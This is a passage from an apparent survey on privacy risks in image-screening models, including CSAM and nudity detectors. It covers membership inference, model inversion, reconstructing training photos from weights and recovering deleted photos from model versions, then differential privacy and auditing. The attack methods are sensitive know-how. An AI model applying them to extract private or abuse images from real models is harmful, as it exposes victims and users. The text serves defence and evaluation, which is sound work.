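Keeping the photos on people's devices offers only limited protection against membership inference. In *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026) attacked models that classify aerial images. The attack had an estimated 78.5% chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member after central training and 69.5% after federated averaging, compared with 50% for guessing. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 8.7% and 7.6% of members respectively. This comparison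 is rough because the dataset has only 2,100 images, and 0.1% of them is about two.

### Turning a class into a picture

Model inversion doesn't require a candidate photo. The attacker chooses one of the model's classes and searches for a picture that the model assigns to it with high confidence. Adjusting raw pixels tends to produce meaningless patterns, so newer attacks search among the outputs of an image generator $G$ trained on public photos:

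$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \log p\big(y \mid G(z)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the class and $z$ is the list of numbers from which the generator makes a picture.

The picture an attacker can recover depends on what the class contains. Each class of a face recogniser is one person, so a picture that scores highly for it may well look like that person. The class "nude" in a screening model covers thousands of people, so the best-scoring picture will probably show a generic naked body. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of an attack that produces cats and dogs from a cat-and-dog classifier, but none from the training set. The attacker learns what sort of data to expect, which is already clear from the name of a nudity detector.

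Personalisation weakens this protection. If a phone retrains a network on one owner's private photos, the "private" class may consist mostly of photos of the owner's body and bedroom, and inverting the network could reveal both. The same could happen to a CSAM detector if one widely circulated series of images dominated its training set.

Inversion attacks on face recognisers are also more effective than published tests suggested. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) made simple changes to existing attacks and tested them on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photos. Models leaked training images at 1.16 to 6.59 times the previously measured rates, with the largest increases for defences previously reported to give the strongest privacy.

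Smith and colleagues also found that models which are harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to a picture tend to leak more about their training photos. If this holds for detectors, it would be a problem for anyone building a CSAM detector. Offenders have good reason to alter pictures to evade detection, but protecting the detector against such changes could make it easier to invert.

### Rebuilding individual photos from the weights

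For some small networks, an attacker with the weights can recover training photos. If the weights of a single-output model such as PrivLEX start at zero, training turns them into one weighted sum of all the photos' numbers. As with that model's updates, an attacker can't separate the sum into its parts. But a network with hundreds of neurons contains hundreds of such sums, each combining the photos in different proportions, and together they may be enough to recover individual photos.

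Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack on two-class networks. It relies on a theorem about certain simple networks after very long training. Up to a scaling factor, the weights $\theta$ come to satisfy

$$\theta = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a training photo, $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on its class, $\Phi$ is the network's raw output and $\nabla_\theta \Phi$ describes how that output changes with each weight. The attacker knows $\theta$, starts with random pictures and random values of $\lambda_i$, and adjusts both until the two sides match.

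The number $\lambda_i$ is nonzero only for the photos closest to the boundary between the classes, so the attack can recover only those photos. In a privacy adviser, they would be the photos that were hardest for the model to classify as private or public.

In the main test, a network with three fully connected layers learned to tell animals from vehicles using 500 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The network has about 4.1 million weights and the pictures contain about 1.5 million numbers, so the attacker has more equations than unknowns. Many of the attacker's reconstructions were recognisable copies of training pictures.

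*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes and to 5,000 pictures, five times as many as Haim and colleagues had used for their largest model. It left ordinary convolutional networks to future work. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) rebuilt a whole training set of 100 pictures almost perfectly, but the attacker also knew the last layer's weights from before training, which an outsider normally wouldn't.

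The most relevant case for screening models is a small head on a frozen encoder. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) trained heads with 500 neurons on the embeddings of 100 photos. The attack first recovered embeddings from the head's weights and then turned them into pictures. It produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings per model. Because inverting each one took half an hour on a graphics processor, the researchers grouped similar candidates and inverted one per group, which let them find good reconstructions without access to the training photos.

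| Attack | Network | Training images | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues | Three fully connected layers | 500, at 32 × 32 pixels | Recognisable copies of pictures near the boundary |
| *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* | Small network with several classes | 5,000 | Some of the training pictures |
| Oz and colleagues | 500-neuron head on a frozen encoder | 100, at 224 × 224 pixels | Pictures clearly resembling some originals, though weaker with CLIP |
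| *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* | Two fully connected layers | 100, at 32 × 32 pixels | Copies that look the same as the originals |

The heads in the third row classified new photos well, most with over 95% accuracy, so useful models can leak this way. Each had about 385,000 weights, five times as many numbers as the 100 embeddings contained. This is another reason to choose the smallest head that works.

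These attacks may also be hard to scale up. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that the equation used by Haim and colleagues has infinitely many false solutions if the attacker knows nothing about the data. For example, the equation may still hold if two real photos are merged into an average or one is split into two. When the researchers shifted every pixel value by an amount the attacker didn't know, the reconstructions looked like averages of several training pictures or failed entirely. Longer training made the attack less reliable, even though the attack depends on a theorem about long training.

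In practice, an attacker does know something about the data. Ordinary pixel values lie in a fixed range, and an image generator can supply detailed information about what photos look like. Refael and colleagues accept that their secret shift isn't a provable defence, since an attacker might work out the shift from the model.

The network's limited size is a more basic obstacle to reconstruction. FLAIR's network has 11 million weights, about as many numbers as 73 photos of 224 by 224 pixels contain. Photos compress well, so this isn't a strict limit, but such a network clearly can't store a million photos in detail. It might still store a few unusual ones. These reconstruction results run up to September 2025, and all concern small networks or small heads.

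### Facts about the whole collection

Property inference targets the training set as a whole instead of any one photo. An attacker might try to estimate what share of a detector's training images show boys, or come from a particular country. Coelho and colleagues point out that even models trained with privacy-preserving techniques can leak such statistics. Differential privacy, for instance, limits the influence of any one photo or person, but a statistic depends on thousands.

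Revealing facts about the training set as a whole probably matters little for a model trained on a million users' albums. A model trained on a police collection might reveal what an investigation has found. The risk is greatest with a model trained on one person's photos, because any fact about the training set is also about that person, such as how many of their private photos are medical.

### On a phone or behind an interface

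A company can put its model on people's phones or keep it on a server and answer requests, as OpenAI does with the CSAM classifier it released in November 2026. For some attacks, the choice matters less than one might expect.

| Attack | Attacker has the weights | Attacker can only send pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Works | Works nearly as well if the service returns confidence scores |
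| Model inversion | Works | Works with scores, and can work with class labels alone |
| Reconstruction from weights | Works on some small networks | Has no weights to start from |

Jebreel and colleagues explain that the model's loss on a photo is the best single clue for membership inference, and an attacker can calculate it from the confidence score and the label. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) reports that generative inversion attacks that only send queries can beat comparable attacks that use the model's weights. Hiding the scores isn't a complete defence, because *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the predicted class. The attack changes a picture slightly, checks whether the predicted class changes, and uses those class changes to decide in which direction to alter the picture next.

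A company that offers the model through an interface can check who its customers are, limit how many pictures they send, and return only a yes or no. It can also give the same answer for similar pictures, as in *Robust Privacy*, which removes the small differences that guide an attacker's search. None of these limits apply once somebody has extracted the model from a phone.

An attacker may also be able to copy the model using only its answers. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, showed that a server could train an imitation of a client's private model from its raw scores on public data, even when that data was unrelated to the private data. Unlike the server in that study, a paying customer of an interface can choose which pictures to send. A copy made this way would help the attacker plan inversion without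 further queries, but it wouldn't contain the original weights, so the equation for reconstructing photos wouldn't apply to it.

### Must a detector trained on abuse images stay secret?

Researchers working on CSAM detection often start from the premise that nobody should publish a model trained on real abuse images, because someone could extract the images from it. The evidence they cite comes from other kinds of model. Ernesto and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Zhang and five colleagues attacked mainly a face recogniser, using model inversion. Coelho and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from a large language model.

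Neither result transfers directly to a CSAM detector. The detector returns only a score, whereas a language model produces text and can repeat a memorised passage word for word when given its beginning. The detector also has a single class for all the victims, while a face recogniser has a class for each person.

The work on small two-class networks is much better evidence, and it suggests a risk that isn't specified in the premise. If a police unit trained a 500-neuron head on 100 labelled images, its set-up would be close to the one that Oz and colleagues attacked successfully, and publishing the head could expose recognisable abuse images. These attacks haven't worked on anything close to a large detector trained on hundreds of thousands of images, though membership inference might work on some of its training images.

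The Brazilian ensemble is harder to judge because its trees don't learn by the small steps that the reconstruction equation describes. But every split in a tree compares a number with a threshold derived from the training vectors, so the trees must contain some information about those vectors, though Ernesto and colleagues did not measure how much.

The fear that offenders would use a published detector to find CSAM is a separate argument, because it doesn't depend on the model's training data. Coelho and colleagues want researchers to share proxy models freely, but they acknowledge that people could misuse them in the same way or use them to check their own illegal files. A detector trained on lawful substitutes would be just as useful to an offender if it worked as well as one trained on real images.

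"Never" therefore goes beyond the evidence on leakage, but secrecy is still the right default. Nobody can recall a published model if a better attack appears next year, and even a rough reconstruction would be another abuse image of a real child. Developers could learn more without touching illegal material by training the same kind of detector on the same number of lawful pictures of consenting adults, publishing it and inviting people to attack it. If attackers recovered the pictures, that would show that the design is unsafe to publish. If they didn't, a custodian would at least have more evidence than results from language models.

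### What deleting a photo can undo

Suppose the woman in the mirror deletes her photo and asks the company to do the same. Erasing the stored copies protects the photo from staff and future intruders and keeps it out of later training, but it doesn't change the current model's weights.

The surest way to remove the photo's influence is to retrain the model without it. This may take only minutes if the model is a small head on a fixed public encoder and the company has kept the other photos' embeddings. Retraining a large network for every deletion request would take too much computation. A developer can instead divide users into groups, train one model per group and combine the models' answers, so that each deletion requires retraining only one model.

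Federated learning makes retraining harder because the server never had the photos. The phones from earlier rounds would have to take part again, and many will be offline or have changed owners.

Machine unlearning is a shortcut that adjusts the finished weights to resemble those of a model that never trained on the photo. Researchers often check the result with membership inference, but a failed attack proves little. Against the best-protected CIFAR-10 model, the likelihood-ratio attack missed more than 99% of members at the strict setting, even though none of them had been unlearned.

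Deletion can even expose the photo, if somebody has the model from both before and after. The personal model of Serra and colleagues shows this exactly. It stores the average embedding of 16 private photos, $c$. When the owner deletes one, the phone computes a new average of the remaining 15, $c'$. Anyone who finds both averages, perhaps in two successive backups, can calculate the deleted photo's embedding:

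$$e = 16c - 15c'$$

A decoder may then turn $e$ into a picture. With other kinds of model, the difference between two versions is less precise, but it still depends mainly on what the company removed. If the company removes many people's photos in the same update, the difference blends them together, but each photo stays in the model a little longer.

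## Differential privacy: the guarantee and its cost in accuracy

Differential privacy guarantees in advance that a model would turn out almost the same without any one photo, which makes deleting a photo later much less important. The developer adds random noise during training, so the same photos could produce many different models. The guarantee limits how much any one photo can change the probability of each model.

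Suppose $D$ is a training set that includes the photo of the woman in the mirror, $D'$ is the same set without it, and $M$ is the training program. $S$ is any group of possible models, such as all those that give her photo a score above 0.98. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every $S$ and every pair of training sets that differ in one photo. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, add that the inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

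The value of ε limits how far apart the two chances can be. If ε and δ are both 0, the chances are equal and the model can't learn anything from the photos. If ε is 1, a result can be up to 2.7 times as likely with the photo as without it. This factor rises to 7.4 at ε = 2 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

δ is a small allowance for results that break this limit. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, follow the usual practice of keeping it below one divided by the number of training images. The reason is that a program could pick one photo at random from a set of $n$, publish it in full, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/$n$.

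No analysis of the trained model can weaken the guarantee, but every further use of the same photos adds to the privacy loss. Two models trained on the same photos with an ε of 1 each have a joint ε of up to 2, so if a company retrains on the same albums every month, its users lose more privacy each time.

### Clip, sum, add noise and keep count

The standard method of private training is DP-SGD, which adds a few steps to ordinary gradient training:

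1. The program picks a random batch of photos and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips every gradient that is longer than a fixed clipping norm, $C$, by shrinking it to that length. With a norm of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one photo can now change the sum by at most $C$.
4. It adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to the total for each weight. Then it divides by the number of photos and adjusts the weights.
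5. A privacy accountant, which is a program that tracks the total privacy loss, works out the ε so far. Training stops when the budget runs out.

Federated training can use the same steps, with each phone's whole model update in place of one photo's gradient.

The noise does less harm when more people take part. With a clipping norm of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1 on the sum, the average update has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight for 100 clients and 0.0001 for 10,000. If the clients' updates would raise a weight by 0.001 on average, the noise is ten times as large as that change with 100 clients and a tenth as large with 10,000.

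The size of the model matters too, because every weight gets its own noise. With $d$ weights, the total length of the noise is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the noise on each weight. For FLAIR's network of 11 million weights, the noise has length 33 with 100 clients, while the average of the clipped updates has length at most 1. With 10,000 clients, the noise falls to 0.33. For a head the size of PrivLEX's, with 131 weights and a constant, it is only 0.11 even with 100 clients. A small head on a frozen encoder is therefore well suited to private training, as well as to phones.

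Noise of 1 was chosen to simplify the arithmetic and doesn't provide strong privacy on its own. By the formula that Mokhtari and colleagues quote, a single release with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 needs noise of about 9.7 times the clipping norm. Releasing something in every training round increases the noise needed, but using random batches reduces it because any given photo is absent from most rounds. Xu and Chen (2026) note in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* that, for a fixed privacy budget, the variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Four times as many rounds therefore require doubling the noise's standard deviation.

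In Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification*, raising the batch size on ImageNet from 1,024 photos to 65,536 while keeping the number of steps the same cut ε from 980 million to 67,000. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. The larger batch took 64 times as much computation, and an ε of 67,000 is still far too large to protect anybody.

Who adds the noise also matters. If the server adds it, the server receives the unprotected updates, and the guarantee covers only what other people can learn from the model. If each of 10,000 phones adds enough noise to protect itself, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1. Secure aggregation allows a compromise: each phone adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 1 if no fake phones take part.

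### What ε buys against a membership test

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be all the models for which an attacker, after testing the mirror photo, would declare it a member of the training set. If the photo was in the set, the chance of getting such a model is the attack's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the chance is the false positive rate. So

$$\text{true positive rate}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false positive rate}+\delta$$

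The table applies this at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ. The last column gives the largest share of accusations that could be right for the earlier attacker, who has 10,000 candidate photos, 100 of which are members.

| ε | Members an attack can find, at most | Accusations that are right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | Practically all | 91% |

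At ε = 8 the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%. The swapped inequality limits the attack's success rate to 99.97%, so it rules out only a perfect or nearly perfect attack.

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually identify far fewer members. The regularised and pretrained CIFAR-10 model described earlier was trained without differential privacy, yet the likelihood-ratio attack found only 0.5% of its members at this false positive rate, fewer than ε = 2 would permit. But that figure is an average over many photos for one attack, whereas the guarantee holds for each photo separately, including the only picture of a rare skin condition, and for attacks not yet invented.

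Mokhtari and colleagues write that private training "provably prevents" membership inference, model inversion and the extraction of training data. This claim is too strong for an ε of 8, one of the levels in their benchmark. It is also too strong for model inversion at any ε, since an attacker who produces a generic picture of a class isn't relying on any one photo.

### One photo, one account or one person

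A value of ε means little until the developer says what may differ between the two training sets. The weakest common choice is a single photo. If the woman took ten nearly identical pictures in front of the mirror, an attacker only needs evidence of one of them. Removing each picture multiplies the limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per photo becomes ε = 10 for the set.

User-level privacy compares training with and without everything one account contributed, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how many similar pictures the account contributed. Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy* that this can be exponentially stronger than protecting single examples.

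It still doesn't fully cover the partner asleep in the background. Suppose the partner appears in the albums of eight friends and relatives, and the model has a user-level ε of 1. The guarantee for the partner's own account says nothing about those albums. Removing the partner from all eight means changing eight users' data, and the limit becomes

$$\underbrace{e^{1}\times e^{1}\times\dots\times e^{1}}_{8\text{ albums}}=e^{8}\approx 2{,}981$$

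At that level, an attack could find almost every member. Someone who appears in many albums, such as a child whose whole family takes pictures, may have almost no guaranteed protection, even though every account holder has substantial protection.

Ganesh and colleagues propose a stronger definition for this situation. The developer lists everyone each example concerns, and the guarantee applies to training sets that differ in all the examples concerning one person. To keep the noise manageable, the program first selects a subset in which no person appears more than a fixed number of times. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard, so they use a simple greedy method that favours examples involving few people. For photos, this would mean dropping many group pictures.

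Ganesh and colleagues use email as their running example, where the sender and recipients are already on record. To protect bystanders in photos this way, the company would have to recognise their faces, which would mean building a face-recognition index of people who never signed up. A footnote in the paper suggests that developers in this position may have to fall back on ordinary user-level privacy. The definition also protects what the examples contain but not the list of who appears in which, although Ganesh and colleagues think realistic attacks on the list are unlikely. In the case of Alice and Bob, the definition would not protect the fact that they appear together, which is what Bob wanted to keep private.

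For a CSAM detector, the person to protect is the child. Grouping images by seized device wouldn't protect the child, because the same series of images may turn up on hundreds of devices. A police unit that has identified victims could instead group the images by child and limit how many images of each child go into training.

### What private image models lose

Mokhtari and colleagues tested private training on two kinds of medical image, because the usual test collections of cats and lorries say little about sensitive data. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a random picture with a condition above one without it, so guessing scores 50. (The retina scans have five grades of disease, which makes the definition slightly more complicated.)

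| Images | What was trained | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Whole network, from random weights | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Whole network, pretrained on ImageNet | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Small head on a frozen CLIP model | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Retina scans | Whole network, from random weights | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Retina scans | Whole network, pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
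| Retina scans | Small head on a frozen CLIP model | 65.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

At ε = 1, the small head loses less than two points on the X-rays and about eight on the retina scans. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference, since the X-ray set has 224,316 images and the retina set only 35,126. The X-ray figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the guarantee covers one image and the average patient has three or four.

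Mokhtari and colleagues cite a better result from other researchers, whose private X-ray model, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, scored 86.3 at ε = 1 and 89.2 at ε = 8. The best non-private model scored 93.7.

On everyday pictures, pretraining makes a bigger difference. At ε = 1, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a standard private network that started from random weights reached 56.4%. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) raised that 56.4% to 83% with a new method, but the method protects only the images, not their labels. In a screening model, a label that marks a photo as private is also sensitive.

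Of these experiments, the one in *Differential Privacy* (2025) is the closest to a screening model. It trained networks to tell photos of hot dogs from photos of other things. With an ε of 8, a small network was right 56% of the time and found only 34% of the hot dogs. The same design also did poorly without differential privacy, so the noise is probably not the only cause.

Xu and colleagues' DP-FedEmb has the best-known results for user-level privacy with a large image model. It trains a network that turns faces into embeddings. Training such a network usually requires a last layer with 128 weights for each person in the data. For ten million people, that is 1.28 billion weights, all of which would need noise. DP-FedEmb avoids this by splitting the people in each round into random groups, each of which trains its own temporary last layer. The program discards these layers and adds noise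 only to the changes in the rest of the network, which has about 24 million weights.

Regrouping people at random requires having their photos in one place, so the company still holds the photos. The guarantee protects people from whoever receives the model, but not from the company's staff.

Xu and colleagues trained a face-recognition network on 9,047 computer-generated people, with about 2,000 in each round. When set to accept one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, the network recognised 75.5% of matching pairs of faces with ordinary training and 72.4% with DP-FedEmb, a relative drop of about 4%. However, they calculated DP-FedEmb's ε of 3.9 for a hypothetical ten million users, with 131,000 in each round and 64 times as much noise on the sum. Accuracy should hold up if the number of users per round and the noise grow together, and they cite practical experience that supports this, but they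 did not train at that scale.

The largest experiment without extrapolation used data from 98,960 people. The model recognised only 19.8% of matching pairs at an ε of 24.9, which provides practically no privacy guarantee. Strong user-level privacy for a network of this size therefore seems feasible only for companies with millions of users. A screening model should need fewer users because it can work with far fewer trained parameters.

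### The grooming detector

The closest test for child safety is the grooming detector in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning*. It uses a frozen public language model to turn chats into embeddings of 768 numbers, and trains only a weighted sum of those numbers.

| Protection | ε | F1 score | Grooming found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training without noise | None | 0.82 | 85% | 3% |
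| Each user, with noise added by the server | 1 | 0.81 | 86% | 3% |
| Each training example, with noise added on the phone | 1 | 0.77 | 86% | 4% |
| Noise on the embeddings before training | Not comparable | 0.73 | 64% | 2% |

User-level privacy barely reduced accuracy, which is consistent with the arithmetic for small heads, but it requires trusting the server with the unprotected updates. Adding the noise on the phone avoids this, but the ε for that version covers only one phone's training in one round and excludes the added privacy loss when the server picks the same phone again. Adding noise to the embeddings gave the worst tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. The model missed over a third of the grooming, and an attacker could still match 34% of the noisy embeddings to the right originals.

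The results are encouraging but probably too optimistic, because the grooming examples come from chats between offenders and adults posing as children, which differ from real cases. The privacy guarantee also doesn't cover the warm-up data that every phone received. The main set-up simulated 10,000 phones using about 15,200 conversations and gave most phones eleven conversations each, so the average conversation must have been on about seven phones. If the user-level version did the same, its ε of 1 protects a simulated phone much better than it protects any real person in the data.

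### Why rare content loses most

Differentially private training adds the same amount of noise for every class, so a class with few examples is harder to learn. Suppose each passport photo would raise a certain weight by 0.1 after clipping, and the noise added to the sum over the batch is 1. If a batch of 10,000 photos includes 1,000 passports, their combined effect is 100 times the noise. With only five passports, it is half the noise, and the model learns little about passports from that batch.

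Clipping makes this worse. In the simple model at the start, a photo's gradient is proportional to the prediction error. A private photo that scores 0.1 has nine times the error of one that scores 0.9, so its gradient is much longer and clipping shortens it more. Models get rare photos wrong more often.

Xu and Chen analysed this mathematically for a simple two-layer network. In their upper limit on the error, the part due to noise doubles if a group's share of the training data halves. That part also grows if the group's distinguishing features are faint, so unusual examples lose accuracy even within a common class.

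Some of the loss follows from the definition of differential privacy. If only one person's album contains a new design of identity card, user-level privacy requires the model to be almost the same as it would be without that album, so it can't reliably learn the design. It can learn the design once thousands of people have the card. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) makes a similar point about atypical examples, which a model must partly memorise to classify. In its analysis, making the training data more varied in this way didn't improve accuracy under private training. A better algorithm can reduce wasted noise, but it can't remove the conflict between privacy and learning from rare examples.

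FLAIR's score for games collapsed under noise, which shows how severe the effect can be. *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD* (2025) collects earlier studies in which private training also widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups of people, including one on faces where accuracy was lower for Black people than for white people. OpenAI's CSAM classifier already misses more abuse of Black children, and training such a detector with noise could widen that gap.

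How much accuracy differential privacy takes away on a type of image depends on how rare that type is in the training data, not in the world. A custodian with a large collection can put as many abuse images as harmless ones into each batch. A company that trains on phones can't see which phones hold photos of passports, but it could limit each training round to phones with enough labelled examples of both passports and other images. Balancing the two main classes still leaves rare subgroups within them, such as very young children or an unusual kind of document.

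Xu and Chen also found that private training makes models easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to a picture, which is another drawback for a CSAM detector.

### Is public pretraining data really public?

Nearly all the good results above start from a network trained on web images. The ε doesn't cover those images, so the noise doesn't protect the people in them. One of the benchmark's public collections, LAION-2B, consists of captioned pictures from the web, as does the collection with the pregnancy ultrasounds. A company could truthfully advertise a screening model with an ε of 1 even if its encoder had memorised somebody's ultrasound.

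Defenders of the practice can reply that the encoder is already available to everyone. Training a private head on top of it reveals nothing more about the web images, and it lets the company protect its own users with far less noise. Refusing to use the encoder would hurt those users without helping the woman whose ultrasound is in the collection.

This reply is convincing for an encoder that already exists, but it doesn't justify scraping another two billion pictures to train the next one. A company that claims privacy should still say which photos its ε covers and where the rest came from.

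Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini have raised a related doubt, which Mokhtari and colleagues summarise. The "public" images in the usual experiments look very much like the "private" ones, so the results may not carry over to truly sensitive data. Mokhtari and colleagues, who include Tramèr and Kamath, found some support for this. A large CLIP model scored almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 without training on any of its pictures, but only 59 on the X-rays and 51 on the retina scans, where guessing would score 50. Xu and colleagues found that pretraining on pictures of landmarks could make their face model perform worse than it did with no pretraining.

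A model can be trained without public images. Mokhtari and colleagues also tried a network whose first stage uses fixed mathematical filters instead of learned ones. At ε = 1 it scored 78.2 on the X-rays, about two points below the CLIP head, and 63.7 on the retina scans. The approach seems to work less well on everyday pictures, since a similar network reached only about 69% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. Phone photos are more like everyday pictures than X-rays, so a developer who gave up web images would probably lose a lot of accuracy. Licensed photos would be a better substitute than fixed filters.

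### Apple's popular scenes

Apple already uses differential privacy to learn from people's photo libraries, though what it learns is a set of counts and not a detector. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes how the company finds out what people photograph at popular places, so that the Photos app can choose good cover pictures for its collections:

1. A model on the phone labels the owner's photos with categories such as "person" or "sky".
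2. If the owner has agreed to share analytics and has location turned on for photos, the phone picks one random pair of place and category, such as Central Park and "person".
3. It writes the pair as a long list of zeros with a single one, and flips each entry with a certain probability.
4. It splits the list into two shares, as in multi-party computation, and encrypts them for two separate servers.
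5. Each server adds up the shares from a group of 150,000 phones and adds more noise. Combining the two totals gives the approximate counts.

The flips hide what any one phone sent but average out over many phones. Suppose each entry has a 10% chance of flipping and 3,000 of the 150,000 phones picked Central Park and "person". About 2,700 of their ones stay ones, and about 14,700 zeros from other phones become ones, making 17,400 in all. Apple knows the flipping rate, so it can estimate the original 3,000, typically to within about 145. A pair that only 50 phones picked would be indistinguishable from the noise.

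Apple first tried using noise from the phones alone, but needed so much that only the strongest patterns were visible. With the two servers, it counted 4.5 million pairs covering 1.5 million places. One weakness is that the guarantee applies to each set of counts separately. Apple listed formal accounting across several sets as future work.

A screening developer could use the same system to learn how often owners dismiss warnings about documents or nudity, then adjust the thresholds to reduce false alarms, without anyone seeing a photo. This wouldn't train the model to recognise anything new, because a phone sends one noisy entry about one photo and training needs many numbers over many rounds.

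### Private synthetic images

Another option is to train an image generator with differential privacy and then train the screening model on the pictures it generates. Further processing can't weaken the guarantee, so the developer can generate as many pictures as needed, send them to annotators and examine the ones that the screening model gets wrong. This would let developers look at their training data, which the other methods don't allow.

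Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that synthetic data is not inherently private, contrary to common belief. Generators can memorise their training pictures and produce near-copies, so the generator itself needs to be trained with differential privacy. This brings the usual loss of accuracy, and a generator has far more weights than a small classifier.

Private Evolution avoids training. An existing generator makes random pictures. For each private photo, the program finds the generated picture with the closest embedding and adds one to that picture's count. It then adds noise to the counts, keeps the pictures with the highest totals and has the generator make variations on them. After several rounds, the pictures resemble the private collection, though the generator never received a private photo. Researchers from Microsoft presented the method at a workshop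 that Apple (2025) hosted on privacy-preserving machine learning.

Each photo affects only one count per round, so the noise can be modest. But a rare kind of photo adds to few counts and can drop out, as an unpopular scene does in Apple's system. The method also needs a generator that can already make roughly the right pictures. Many commercial generators block nudity, and the American ban on simulated CSAM applies regardless of ε. The approach therefore looks most useful for documents, prescriptions and medical photos.

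### Auditing the guarantee

A differential privacy guarantee depends on a correct proof and correct code. Mokhtari and colleagues note that mistakes in these proofs are notoriously easy to make, and they mark every result on their public leaderboard as unverified until someone else has checked it. Xu and colleagues had to correct their own figures because an earlier draft overlooked that adding or removing one person could change a whole group's update, which can double that person's influence. They also point out that privacy accounting methods often assume one way of picking random batches while the experiments use another.

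An audit looks for such errors by attacking the model. The auditor trains it many times, sometimes with a chosen test picture and sometimes without, and measures how well a membership attack tells the two cases apart. Rearranging the earlier limit shows how large the true ε must be:

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\text{true positive rate}-\delta}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

If an attack finds the picture 5% of the time with a false positive rate of 0.1%, ε is at least 3.9. A developer who had promised an ε of 2 would know something was wrong.

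An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a better attack might succeed. Because of sampling error, the number of trials also limits how large an ε an audit can prove. Even if an attack made no mistakes in 1,000 trials with the picture and 1,000 without it, the auditor could only be confident that each error rate was below about 0.3%, which would show that ε is at least 5.8.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend auditing synthetic data before anyone uses or shares it. The same practice would suit a custodian of sensitive images, such as a police unit training a detector on abuse images. The unit could add a few unusual but lawful pictures to the training set, train the detector, and let outside researchers try to work out which lawful pictures it had used. Nobody would have to test the model with an illegal image, and the unit would learn how much its training code leaks before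 deciding whether to share the model.
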